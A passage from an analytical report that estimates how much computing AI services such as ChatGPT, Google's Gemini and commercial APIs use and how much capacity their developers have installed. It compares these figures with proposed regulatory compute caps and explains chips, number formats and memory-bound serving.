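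A company's business customers can therefore use more computing than its chatbot, even when the chatbot has far more users. But the API count may include input that the models reuse from a cache, while the ChatGPT estimate excludes nine tenths of the input because it is cached. If the estimate included that input, ChatGPT's 51,000 messages a second would come to about 460 million tokens, almost twice the API's total.

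The computing used by agents is harder to estimate. An agent works through a task in many steps, and at each step it sends the growing record of its work back to the model. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its product ChatGPT Work have over 35 million weekly users combined, only 3% of ChatGPT's audience. But agent users can each use far more tokens than chat users. Epoch AI notes that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23.5 million per person per day. An average ChatGPT user, at 3.7 messages a day and 9,000 tokens a message, would use about 33,000 a day, even including cached input. The average Meta employee therefore used as many tokens as about 700 ChatGPT users.

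If the 35 million users of Codex and ChatGPT Work averaged 1% of the tokens a Meta employee uses, they would use 8.2 trillion tokens a day. Processing these with the reference model would take 1.9 x 10^19 FLOP/s, about as much as all of ChatGPT's ordinary messages. Caching could cut this by a large factor, because much of an agent's input is text it has sent before, but heavier use could just as easily raise it. The API count may already include some of these tokens, so adding the two figures could count some tokens twice.

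### Google's total

Google publishes the most useful figure of any company, since it counts tokens directly. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put the total at over 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 x 10^15) tokens a month "across our surfaces". An average month has 2.63 million seconds, so Google processed about 1.2 billion tokens a second:

3.2 x 10^15 tokens / 2.63 x 10^6 seconds = 1.22 x 10^9 tokens per second

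At two operations per active parameter, this takes 7 x 10^19 FLOP/s with 30 billion active parameters, 2.4 x 10^20 with 100 billion and 7 x 10^20 with 300 billion. The total crosses 10^20 at the size N where

2 x N x 1.22 x 10^9 = 10^20

which gives N = 41 billion active parameters. This break-even size is more informative than any single estimate of the rate, because it turns the question into one about Google's models. If the average token passes through more than 41 billion active parameters, Google exceeded 10^20 FLOP/s in May 2026, provided that the models really processed every token in the count.

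Google doesn't disclose the size of its models, but indirect evidence mostly suggests that those it uses for the mass market are small. Since 9 October 2026, free users of the Gemini app have had only Flash-Lite, Google's lightest model (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, called the Flash series, the next size up, Google's "workhorse" and said that an answer in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, cost less than at any time since launch. But better chips or software may also make answers cheaper, and a cheap model isn't necessarily tiny. For example, Google presents Gemini 3.5 Flash as comparable to the best models at less than half the price.

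A mixture of model sizes is more realistic than a single average size. In May the API handled 19 billion tokens a minute, or 317 million a second. If those tokens went through models with 100 billion active parameters and all of Google's other tokens went through models with 20 billion, the API would use 6.3 x 10^19 FLOP/s and the other tokens 3.6 x 10^19. The sum is 9.9 x 10^19 FLOP/s, so close to 10^20 that Google could have been above or below it in May.

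### What Google's count includes

Business customers using the API account for 317 million tokens a second, about 26% of the total, assuming that "our surfaces" covers the API, as Pichai's presentation suggests. The AI tools used by Google's own programmers processed over 3 trillion tokens a day, or 35 million a second, which is 3% of the total. With the reference model, that takes 7 x 10^18 FLOP/s, more than twice what ChatGPT needed in mid-2025 to give 500-token answers to all its users worldwide.

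This leaves about 870 million tokens a second for everything else, including Search, the Gemini app, and AI features in products such as Gmail, Docs and YouTube. Search is probably the largest of these. AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May, compared with over 1 billion for AI Mode and over 900 million for the Gemini app. Dividing the 870 million tokens a second among the users of AI Overviews gives each about 30,000 tokens a day, or over 20,000 words. The average user doesn't read that much AI-written text in a day, so most of the tokens must be input, such as web pages that the model summarizes, or hidden reasoning.

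Epoch AI also thinks that Google's total very likely includes input tokens. At its assumed ratio of 8,000 input tokens to 1,000 output tokens, Google's models would produce only about 130 million output tokens a second. This distinction hardly affects the realised rate, because reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one.

Hidden reasoning makes token counts a poor measure of how much people use a service. Google's monthly token total more than doubled from May to June 2025. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* suggests that reasoning models explain much of the jump, since Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor. The models still perform operations for those tokens, so the realised rate of operations rises even if people ask no more questions.

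Cached tokens have the opposite effect, because a service may count them as processed even though they take few operations. Pichai does not specify whether Google counts them. If half of the 1.2 billion tokens a second came from a cache, the reference case would fall from 2.4 x 10^20 to 1.2 x 10^20 FLOP/s, and the break-even size would double to 82 billion. At 80%, the break-even size would be about 200 billion. For a model of the reference size, the total drops below 10^20 FLOP/s once the cached share exceeds 59%.

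A cached share that high is plausible for agents, which send the same text repeatedly, but less plausible for search summaries, where the model reads different pages for each query. Caching could therefore shrink the API's part of the total the most. The API is also where customers are most likely to use large models.

Very small models may also process some of the counted tokens. A feature that sorts emails or suggests a reply needs far fewer than 41 billion active parameters. If "our surfaces" includes such features, they raise the token count much more than the number of operations.

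### The October and December figures

Google's latest company-wide total is from May 2026, but it has since updated the API figure twice. The API processed about 22 billion tokens a minute in July and nearly 32 billion in October, according to Pichai and Rijo. The October rate is 533 million tokens a second, which requires 1.1 x 10^20 FLOP/s with the reference model. The break-even size for the API alone is about 94 billion active parameters.

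If Google's other traffic had stayed at its May level, the total in October would have been about 1.4 billion tokens a second, with a break-even size of 35 billion active parameters. If that traffic had grown as fast as the API, the total would have been about 2 billion, with a break-even size of 24 billion. The mixture with 100 billion active parameters for the API and 20 billion for the rest came to almost exactly 10^20 operations per second in May. It would have reached 1.4 x 10^20 in October even with no growth outside the API, but only about 6 x 10^19 if 80% of the API's tokens came from a cache.

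Google is now more likely than not performing more than 10^20 operations per second if its token counts exclude cached input, but quite possibly fewer if they include it.

EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that Google's model reached that total between its launch on 18 November 2026 and 4 December. Over 16 days that averages 72 million tokens a second, about 14% of the API's October rate. At the reference size, Neon's API traffic takes 1.4 x 10^19 FLOP/s. At that token rate, Neon would need about 700 billion active parameters to reach 10^20 FLOP/s. Its current rate is probably higher, because the average covers its first weeks, when customers were still switching to it.

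### The Gemini app alone

Google's total is a poor measure of the use of the Gemini app, the product most like ChatGPT. The app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, but Google gives no count of its messages or tokens. Its monthly users are also not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly users, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month.

The Gemini app's traffic can be roughly estimated from market shares. According to figures cited by Rijo from the audience-measurement company Comscore, Gemini received 30% of American prompts to seven AI assistants in June 2026, and ChatGPT received 50%. If the same ratio held worldwide and ChatGPT received 4.4 billion messages a day, the Gemini app would get about 2.6 billion, or 31,000 a second. At 1,800 new tokens each, the reference model would need 1.1 x 10^19 FLOP/s, about 5% of Google's total in the reference case.

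The estimate is weak because Comscore did not disclose the size of its panel or its margin of error, and American habits may differ from those elsewhere. Yet the app would still account for a minority of Google's tokens under quite different assumptions. If the number of messages were the same and each used 9,000 tokens, cached or not, the app would account for 275 million tokens a second, or 23% of the May total.

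People had also made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models by May 2026. Pichai described this as a success of the past year, and spread over a full year it is about 1,600 images a second. At that rate, the hypothetical image generator that takes 2.4 x 10^15 FLOP per image would need 4 x 10^18 FLOP/s. That is under 2% of Google's total in the reference case. If people made all the images in the Gemini app, however, they would take a third as much computing as the app's text. There is no comparable count of video clips.

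### Other services and the world

Companies publish token counts per minute, per day and per month, which makes them hard to compare at a glance. With the reference model, all of the following correspond to 10^20 FLOP/s:

- 500 million tokens a second
- 30 billion tokens a minute
- 43 trillion tokens a day
- 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month

The same conversion applies to other mass services, such as Meta AI or Doubao, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance. Either would reach 10^20 FLOP/s at 43 trillion tokens a day if its average model were as large as the reference model, or at 144 trillion if its average model had 30 billion active parameters. Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which is 23 million a second, or 4.6 x 10^18 FLOP/s, far below 10^20. That is still more than ChatGPT needed in mid-2025 to give its 500-token answers to over 700 million people, though Meta has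 only 85,000 employees.

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that providers worldwide process a total of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. This is about 5 billion a second, four times Google's traffic in May. Processing them with the reference model would take 10^21 FLOP/s, with low and high cases of 3 x 10^20 and 3 x 10^21. The break-even size at this volume is only 10 billion active parameters. Even if every token went through a model as small as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the total would be about 9 x 10^19 FLOP/s, assuming Epoch AI's ratio of input to output tokens.

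The worldwide figure is hard to check from company announcements. Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second and the 250 million from OpenAI's API account for less than a third of it. ChatGPT might add another 460 million if cached input is counted. The remaining 3 billion or so would have to come from companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers. That is possible, given how many tokens coding agents use, but it would not be surprising if the worldwide figure were off by a factor of two. An error of that size would change the break-even size to 5 or 20 billion, and most large models would still be above it.

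### The range for each service

The table gives the realised rates in FLOP/s. The last column shows how large the average model would have to be for the service to reach 10^20 FLOP/s, using the middle case's token counts.

| Service | Low | Middle | High | Active parameters needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, messages only | 9 x 10^17 | 1.8 x 10^19 | 4 x 10^20 | 550 billion |
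| Gemini app, text only | 5 x 10^17 | 1.1 x 10^19 | 2.5 x 10^20 | 910 billion |
| OpenAI's API, earlier in 2026 | 1.5 x 10^19 | 5 x 10^19 | 1.5 x 10^20 | 200 billion |
| Google's API, October 2026 | 3.2 x 10^19 | 1.1 x 10^20 | 3.2 x 10^20 | 94 billion |
| All of Google, May 2026 | 7 x 10^19 | 2.4 x 10^20 | 7 x 10^20 | 41 billion |
| All of Google, May 2026, if half the tokens came from a cache | 4 x 10^19 | 1.2 x 10^20 | 4 x 10^20 | 82 billion |
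| All providers worldwide | 3 x 10^20 | 10^21 | 3 x 10^21 | 10 billion |

For ChatGPT, the low case combines 2.6 billion messages a day, 500 tokens per message and 30 billion active parameters. The high case combines 6.6 billion messages, 9,000 tokens and 300 billion active parameters. The Gemini app's cases use 60% as many messages and are otherwise the same. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true rates for the two chatbots are probably well inside these ranges. The other rows vary only the size of the model.

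The spread in the chatbot estimates comes mostly from the number of new tokens per message, which differs by a factor of 18 between the low and high cases, compared with 10 for model size and 2.5 for the number of messages. The average number of tokens per message, with cached tokens listed separately, would therefore narrow the ChatGPT estimate much more than a current message count from OpenAI would. Google's published count already includes the length of requests, so the largest unknown there is the size of the average model, followed by the share of tokens that come from a cache.

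## How much computing capacity do the companies behind these services have?

The companies behind the largest American chatbots each have installed capacity several times Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 x 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 times the cap, and Google was running about twice as much hardware. OpenAI has probably tripled its capacity since then. At least seven individual data centres also exceed the cap. All of these are peak figures, and the company totals include chips for research and training as well as chips that serve users.

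### The caps in chips, racks and megawatts

An H100 peaks at 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 H100s reach the proposed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 are enough. Nvidia's newer GB200 also works on 4-bit numbers, at 10^16 FLOP/s per chip. Epoch AI rates a rack of 72 at 7.2 x 10^17 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, so 139 racks, or about 10,000 chips, reach the cap.

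| Chip and number format | Peak per chip (FLOP/s) | Chips for 10^20 FLOP/s | Racks of 72 | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 10^15 | 100,000 | – | 145 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 2 x 10^15 | 50,000 | – | 73 MW |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2.5 x 10^15 | 40,000 | 556 | 84 MW |
| GB200, 8-bit | 5 x 10^15 | 20,000 | 278 | 42 MW |
| GB200, 4-bit | 10^16 | 10,000 | 139 | 21 MW |
| GB300, 4-bit | 1.5 x 10^16 | 6,700 | 93 | 15 MW |

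IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment needs at its peak. The last column uses estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) of about 1,450 watts for an H100, 2,090 for a GB200 and 2,220 for a GB300, including each chip's share of the surrounding equipment. Epoch AI says cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50%.

A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s equals the capacity of 14 GB200 racks in 4-bit arithmetic. One GB200 rack exceeds ControlAI's licence threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s in any format. The same rack is below Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, but a GB300 rack, at 1.08 x 10^18 in 4-bit, is just above it. MIRI's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s is equivalent to about six GB200s, or a twelfth of a rack.

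### Why the number format matters

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplication circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip of a given size can process more of them per second. Language models still work fairly well with the rounding that shorter numbers require. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit arithmetic for the weights and 8-bit for attention when it modelled how Kimi K2.6 is served, so a service may use two formats to produce the same answer.

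If a limit on installed capacity doesn't specify the number format, an operator could rate 40,000 GB200s at 10^20 FLOP/s, their 16-bit peak, and then run them in 4-bit at up to four times that speed. New chips also don't improve equally in every format. The GB300 is 50% faster than the GB200 in 4-bit, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists the same 8-bit capacity for 110,000 chips of either type.

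A 2023 proposal on LessWrong would convert operations in all number formats into "standard FLOPs". It gives a 4-bit multiplication a weight of 0.7, an 8-bit one 1.0, a 16-bit one 1.2, a 32-bit one 1.3 and a 64-bit one 1.33. The weights are meant to reflect how much each operation contributes to a model's quality. Under the proposal, they are negotiable and could be set by comparing how well models predict text when their training differs only in number format. The proposal was designed for limits on the total size of a computation, but the same weights could apply to limits on speed.

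With these weights, reaching 10^20 standard FLOP/s would take about 14,000 GB200s in 4-bit, 20,000 in 8-bit or 33,000 in 16-bit. The largest count is 2.3 times the smallest, compared with four times for unweighted operations. Removing the difference would require weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, proportional to the time each operation takes on the chip. That would amount to counting chips, and would ignore that a company gets more useful work out of a chip by switching to shorter numbers.

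Epoch AI uses a simpler method, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second to get a number of H100-equivalents. Most AI chips are half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit, so the number is about the same in either format.

### From OpenAI's electricity to its chips

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can use, but not how many chips they contain. The total was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the last figure to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

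Epoch AI considers it 90% likely that OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure measures IT power and 10% likely that it measures the power of the whole facility, which would leave less for the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate, which also allows for rounding and errors in OpenAI's figure, is 1.95 GW of IT power.

How much computing that power supports depends on the chips, because newer ones do more computing per watt. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of up to six months for installation. With 1,950 megawatts, OpenAI could run about 1.3 million H100s or 930,000 of the newer GB200s, which are equivalent to about 2.4 million H100s. The estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents lies between these two extremes.

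In 16-bit arithmetic, 1.74 million H100-equivalents can perform 1.7 x 10^21 FLOP/s, with an interval of about 1.3 to 2.2 x 10^21. In 8-bit arithmetic, they can perform twice as many.

Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the estimated rate of spending at the end of 2025 by the hourly price of renting a chip gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with a wider interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods use different inputs, so their agreement is good evidence for the result. Even if the 1.9 GW figure is facility power, OpenAI had just over a million H100-equivalents, or ten times Aguirre's cap.

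### The other developers

No other large developer has disclosed its capacity as directly. OpenAI, a competitor, estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's power, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it, since Amazon's Trainium chips probably make up about half of its fleet. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's capacity at 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

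For Google, Epoch AI starts from chip sales. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, mostly its own TPU chips, and had about 3.4 million of them running. The harder question is how many of those worked for Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents out chips but also runs Gemini for corporate customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

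3.4 million x (0.5 x 0.35 + 0.5 x 0.57) = about 1.6 million H100-equivalents

The two percentages are largely guesswork, and the 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. The company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running, but it uses many of them to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assigns about half to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's leading models, and adds a small amount of rented capacity. The estimate for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok chatbot, is firmer because its parent company, SpaceX, listed chip counts in a stock market filing.

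These estimates leave out ByteDance because Epoch AI has so far covered only American developers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Chinese companies together own 1.12 million of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. They describe these as chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure gives a weak upper bound for ByteDance, which can own only part of the 1.12 million. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips, and Chinese companies can also rent capacity abroad.

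### Growth during 2026

No public estimate covers every company's fleet for late 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips also provide more computing per dollar, so Epoch AI expected OpenAI's capacity to more than triple. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. If all of OpenAI's additional 3 to 4 GW powered chips as efficient as the GB200, the company would have 5 to 7 million H100-equivalents, or 5 to 7 x 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

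Some of Anthropic's growth can be traced to individual sites. Its main campus, which Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana, grew from about 470,000 H100-equivalents to 818,000. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists another 276,000 that Anthropic has rented from SpaceX since May, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts a site called Lake Mariner at 293,000 since the end of October. If Anthropic kept everything it had in 2025, these additions bring its total to about 2.1 million. This total excludes the part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest site, that Anthropic also rents. The forecast of 5 to 6 GW would mean more than 4 million H100-equivalents even if efficiency did not improve.

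SpaceX has expanded too, but it now rents out much of its hardware. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and Google agreed to rent about 280,000 from SpaceX starting in October. That leaves at most about 1.2 million there for SpaceXAI, and fewer after subtracting Anthropic's share.

The estimate for Google's own fleet is the hardest to update. Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing to roughly triple in 2026. If Google kept pace, it would have about 10 million H100-equivalents running by the end of that year. That figure is an extrapolation from an industry trend and could easily be wrong by several million.

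| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | 16-bit FLOP/s | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 1.7 x 10^21 | Perhaps 5 to 7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 1.6 x 10^21 | No estimate |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 1.2 x 10^21 | At least about 2.1 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 1.0 x 10^21 | No total; Meta's largest site has 0.77 million |
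| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | 6 x 10^20 | At most about 1.2 million at Colossus 2 |
| ByteDance | No estimate | – | One probable site of roughly 0.1 million |

Even at the lower ends of the intervals, the computing capacity of each of the five American developers' fleets is at least five times Aguirre's cap.

### Rented chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. If a regulator assigned each chip to its owner, the two companies would have almost no capacity on record, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle would have a great deal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that these four and Meta own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity.

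SpaceXAI owns the chips at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and Anthropic uses all of them, so the site's capacity could be counted under either company. Its 2.8 x 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic is enough to put either one above the cap. Adding a list of owners to a list of users would count the site twice. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also rents chips from SpaceX.

Cloud companies also run other developers' models for their own customers, as Microsoft does when it sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's 1.9 GW probably excludes this hardware, which could increase the total by up to about 25%. OpenAI has no direct control over the hardware and, since renegotiating its contract in April 2026, earns no share of the revenue. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the computing when Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access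 to Claude, so the estimate for Anthropic includes that capacity. A fair comparison would have to either include or exclude such capacity for both companies.

### Single sites

A single data centre can exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. Colossus 1 was the first site in Epoch AI's series of record holders to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, in September 2024. The largest sites now have about ten times that capacity.

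| Site | H100-equivalents | 16-bit FLOP/s | 8-bit FLOP/s | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1.5 x 10^21 | 2.9 x 10^21 | 1,246 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 1.0 x 10^21 | 2.0 x 10^21 | 824 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 8.2 x 10^20 | 1.6 x 10^21 | 1,037 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 7.7 x 10^20 | 1.5 x 10^21 | 676 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 7.7 x 10^20 | 1.5 x 10^21 | 636 MW |
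| Anthropic Lake Mariner | 293,000 | 2.9 x 10^20 | 5.8 x 10^20 | 210 MW |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 2.8 x 10^20 | 5.5 x 10^20 | 340 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 8 x 10^19 | 1.6 x 10^20 | 170 MW |

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres, and its computing speed is above Aguirre's cap in 8-bit arithmetic but below it in 16-bit. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity by identifying the cooling units in satellite images and calculating how much heat they could remove. They inferred that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Coloured blurs on some fans showed that they were turning, a sign that the buildings were in use. Only three of the four buildings are running so far, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that about a quarter of the rack space is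 empty, which reduces the figure to 170 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the racks hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The 90% interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the site could be above or below 10^20 FLOP/s in either format. The fourth building, due to open in December 2026, would raise the central estimate to 104,000 H100-equivalents, just over the cap in 16-bit.

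Colossus 2 has about 18 times Horinger's capacity, based on Epoch AI's revised estimate of 1.475 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. The earlier estimate of 1.1 million put the ratio at about 14. Colossus 2 has only about seven times as much IT power, because its Nvidia chips perform about 2.5 times as many operations per watt. If a regulator limited megawatts instead of operations, an operator with more efficient chips could therefore do considerably more computing under the same limit.

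Estimates for individual sites can change abruptly. Epoch AI expects the power figures in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, but computing capacity is less certain because it also depends on the type of chip. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after concluding that many of its chips were weaker models, though the site's estimated power hardly changed.

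ByteDance probably also has a site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye think its capacity is likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's, but Epoch AI labels ByteDance's ownership of the chips as speculative.

### The world total

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 of GB300s, according to Epoch AI. Their combined peak in 4-bit arithmetic is

27,000 x 7.2 x 10^17 + 21,000 x 1.08 x 10^18 = 4.2 x 10^22 FLOP/s

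or 420 times Aguirre's cap. These racks made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing. All AI chips together came to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which is 2 x 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 4 x 10^22 in 8-bit.

Not all of those chips were running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if the delay averages three months, and 12 million if it averages six. OpenAI's share of the operating total was therefore between 10% and 15%, and the five American developers together probably had less than half of it.

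The unidentified capacity is also large compared with the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to specific companies. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents can perform 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, ten times the cap, although nothing suggests they are all in one place or under one owner.

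## Why is installed capacity so much larger than the work done for users?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips could perform about 1.7 x 10^21 FLOP/s, nearly 600 times the 3 x 10^18 that ChatGPT needed in mid-2025 to write 500-token answers. Research and training took at least half of that capacity, and chips that write text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Business customers, heavier requests and reserves for busy hours explain much of the rest. Across all of a large developer's services, installed capacity is probably 10 to 100 times the rate of computing actually achieved.

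Part of the 600-fold gap arises because the message count is from mid-2025, while the fleet size is from the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. If it grew at a constant rate, it had about 820,000 in the middle of the year, or 8.2 x 10^20 FLOP/s, which lowers the ratio to about 270. The estimate of 3 x 10^18 FLOP/s for user work also leaves out prompts and hidden reasoning. At 1,800 new tokens per message, ChatGPT needed 1.1 x 10^19 FLOP/s, which lowers the ratio further to about 75.

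### Research and training

AI developers have generally spent more on computing for research and training than on serving users. Epoch AI compiled spending figures for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 from press reports. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the documents they published when they went public.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving | Serving share |
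|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The 2025 row for OpenAI comes from company accounts described in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. TechSpot reports the same research payment to Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks the split was closer to even, with about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training, though its analysis of OpenAI's profits assumed that 40% of computing went to serving. A range of 35 to 50% for serving covers all of these estimates.

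Epoch AI estimates that 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 paid for the training runs that produced released models, and most of the rest went to experiments and other development work. Research and training probably account for an even larger share of operations than of spending, because training typically reaches 30 to 50% of a chip's peak speed, well above the usual rate for serving.

Serving has probably taken a larger share of computing in 2026, at least at Anthropic. The company spent about $1.50 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent less than 50 cents per dollar, or $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue comes from serving customers, so either serving now takes a larger share of the computing or Anthropic earns much more from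 each unit of it, and both are likely. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, but Sacra, an investor-research site, notes that this includes spending beyond serving customers, so it is only an upper limit on the cost of serving.

### Why chips wait for memory

A chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. In Epoch AI's model of a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, the rack performs up to 7.2 x 10^17 operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic and reads up to 576 trillion bytes a second from memory. To write one token for one user, the rack needs 32 billion weights of half a byte each. Fetching them takes about 28 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a microsecond. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

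Services get around this by handling many users in a batch. At each step, the rack fetches the weights once and applies them to the next token of every user's answer. A large batch needs nearly all of the model's experts, so the rack has to fetch all one trillion weights. Each user also adds some memory traffic, because the model must reread the stored keys and values of that user's conversation for every new token.

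For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI gets these times for a batch of B users, in milliseconds:

moving data: 869 + 0.5 x B

calculating: 1.5 x B

About two thirds of the calculating time goes to reading prompts, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Operators can overlap this with writing other answers, which is limited by memory speed. With this technique, called chunked prefill, the batch takes only as long as the longer of its total calculating time and total memory time. The two are equal at about 870 users. Beyond that, extra users slow everyone's answers without raising the rack's output.

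Caching cuts the time a rack spends calculating but hardly changes the time it spends moving data. If 90% of each prompt is already in the cache, the rack skips most of the arithmetic for reading the prompt, and calculating time falls to roughly 0.6 milliseconds per user. The rack still has to move the cached data for every token it writes.

| Users in the batch | Moving data | Calculating, nothing cached | Calculating, 90% of the prompt cached |
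|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | 150 ms (16% of the time for moving data) | 60 ms (7%) |
| 400 | 1,069 ms | 600 ms (56%) | 240 ms (22%) |
| 870 | 1,304 ms | 1,305 ms (100%) | 522 ms (40%) |

Caching therefore reduces the number of operations more than the number of chips, because the service still needs enough memory speed to write the answers. Long new documents have the opposite effect because they add a lot of arithmetic. With 25,000 input tokens, 130 users are enough to keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

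These times assume the hardware meets its specifications. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same core design, on Nvidia chips. The best fit had arithmetic running at 65% of its rated speed and memory at 30%, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The low memory figure partly reflects time chips spend passing data to each other, which the model doesn't represent separately. For the batch of 400 users with cached prompts, 30% memory efficiency alone reduces arithmetic use from 22% of peak to about 7%.

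After these corrections, a fully loaded rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second while processing eight times as many input tokens. The calculations with the model's weights take about 2.3 x 10^17 FLOP/s, a third of the rack's 4-bit peak. This exceeds the rack's 16-bit peak of 1.8 x 10^17 FLOP/s, so a service that uses numbers shorter than 16 bits could in principle exceed 100% of its 16-bit rating. In practice few services would come close, because the estimate assumes a full batch at every moment and no reuse of earlier work.

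Speculative decoding narrows the gap between memory and arithmetic because each fetch of the weights serves several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that it raises the rack's total output, with reading included, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

### How busy serving chips are in practice

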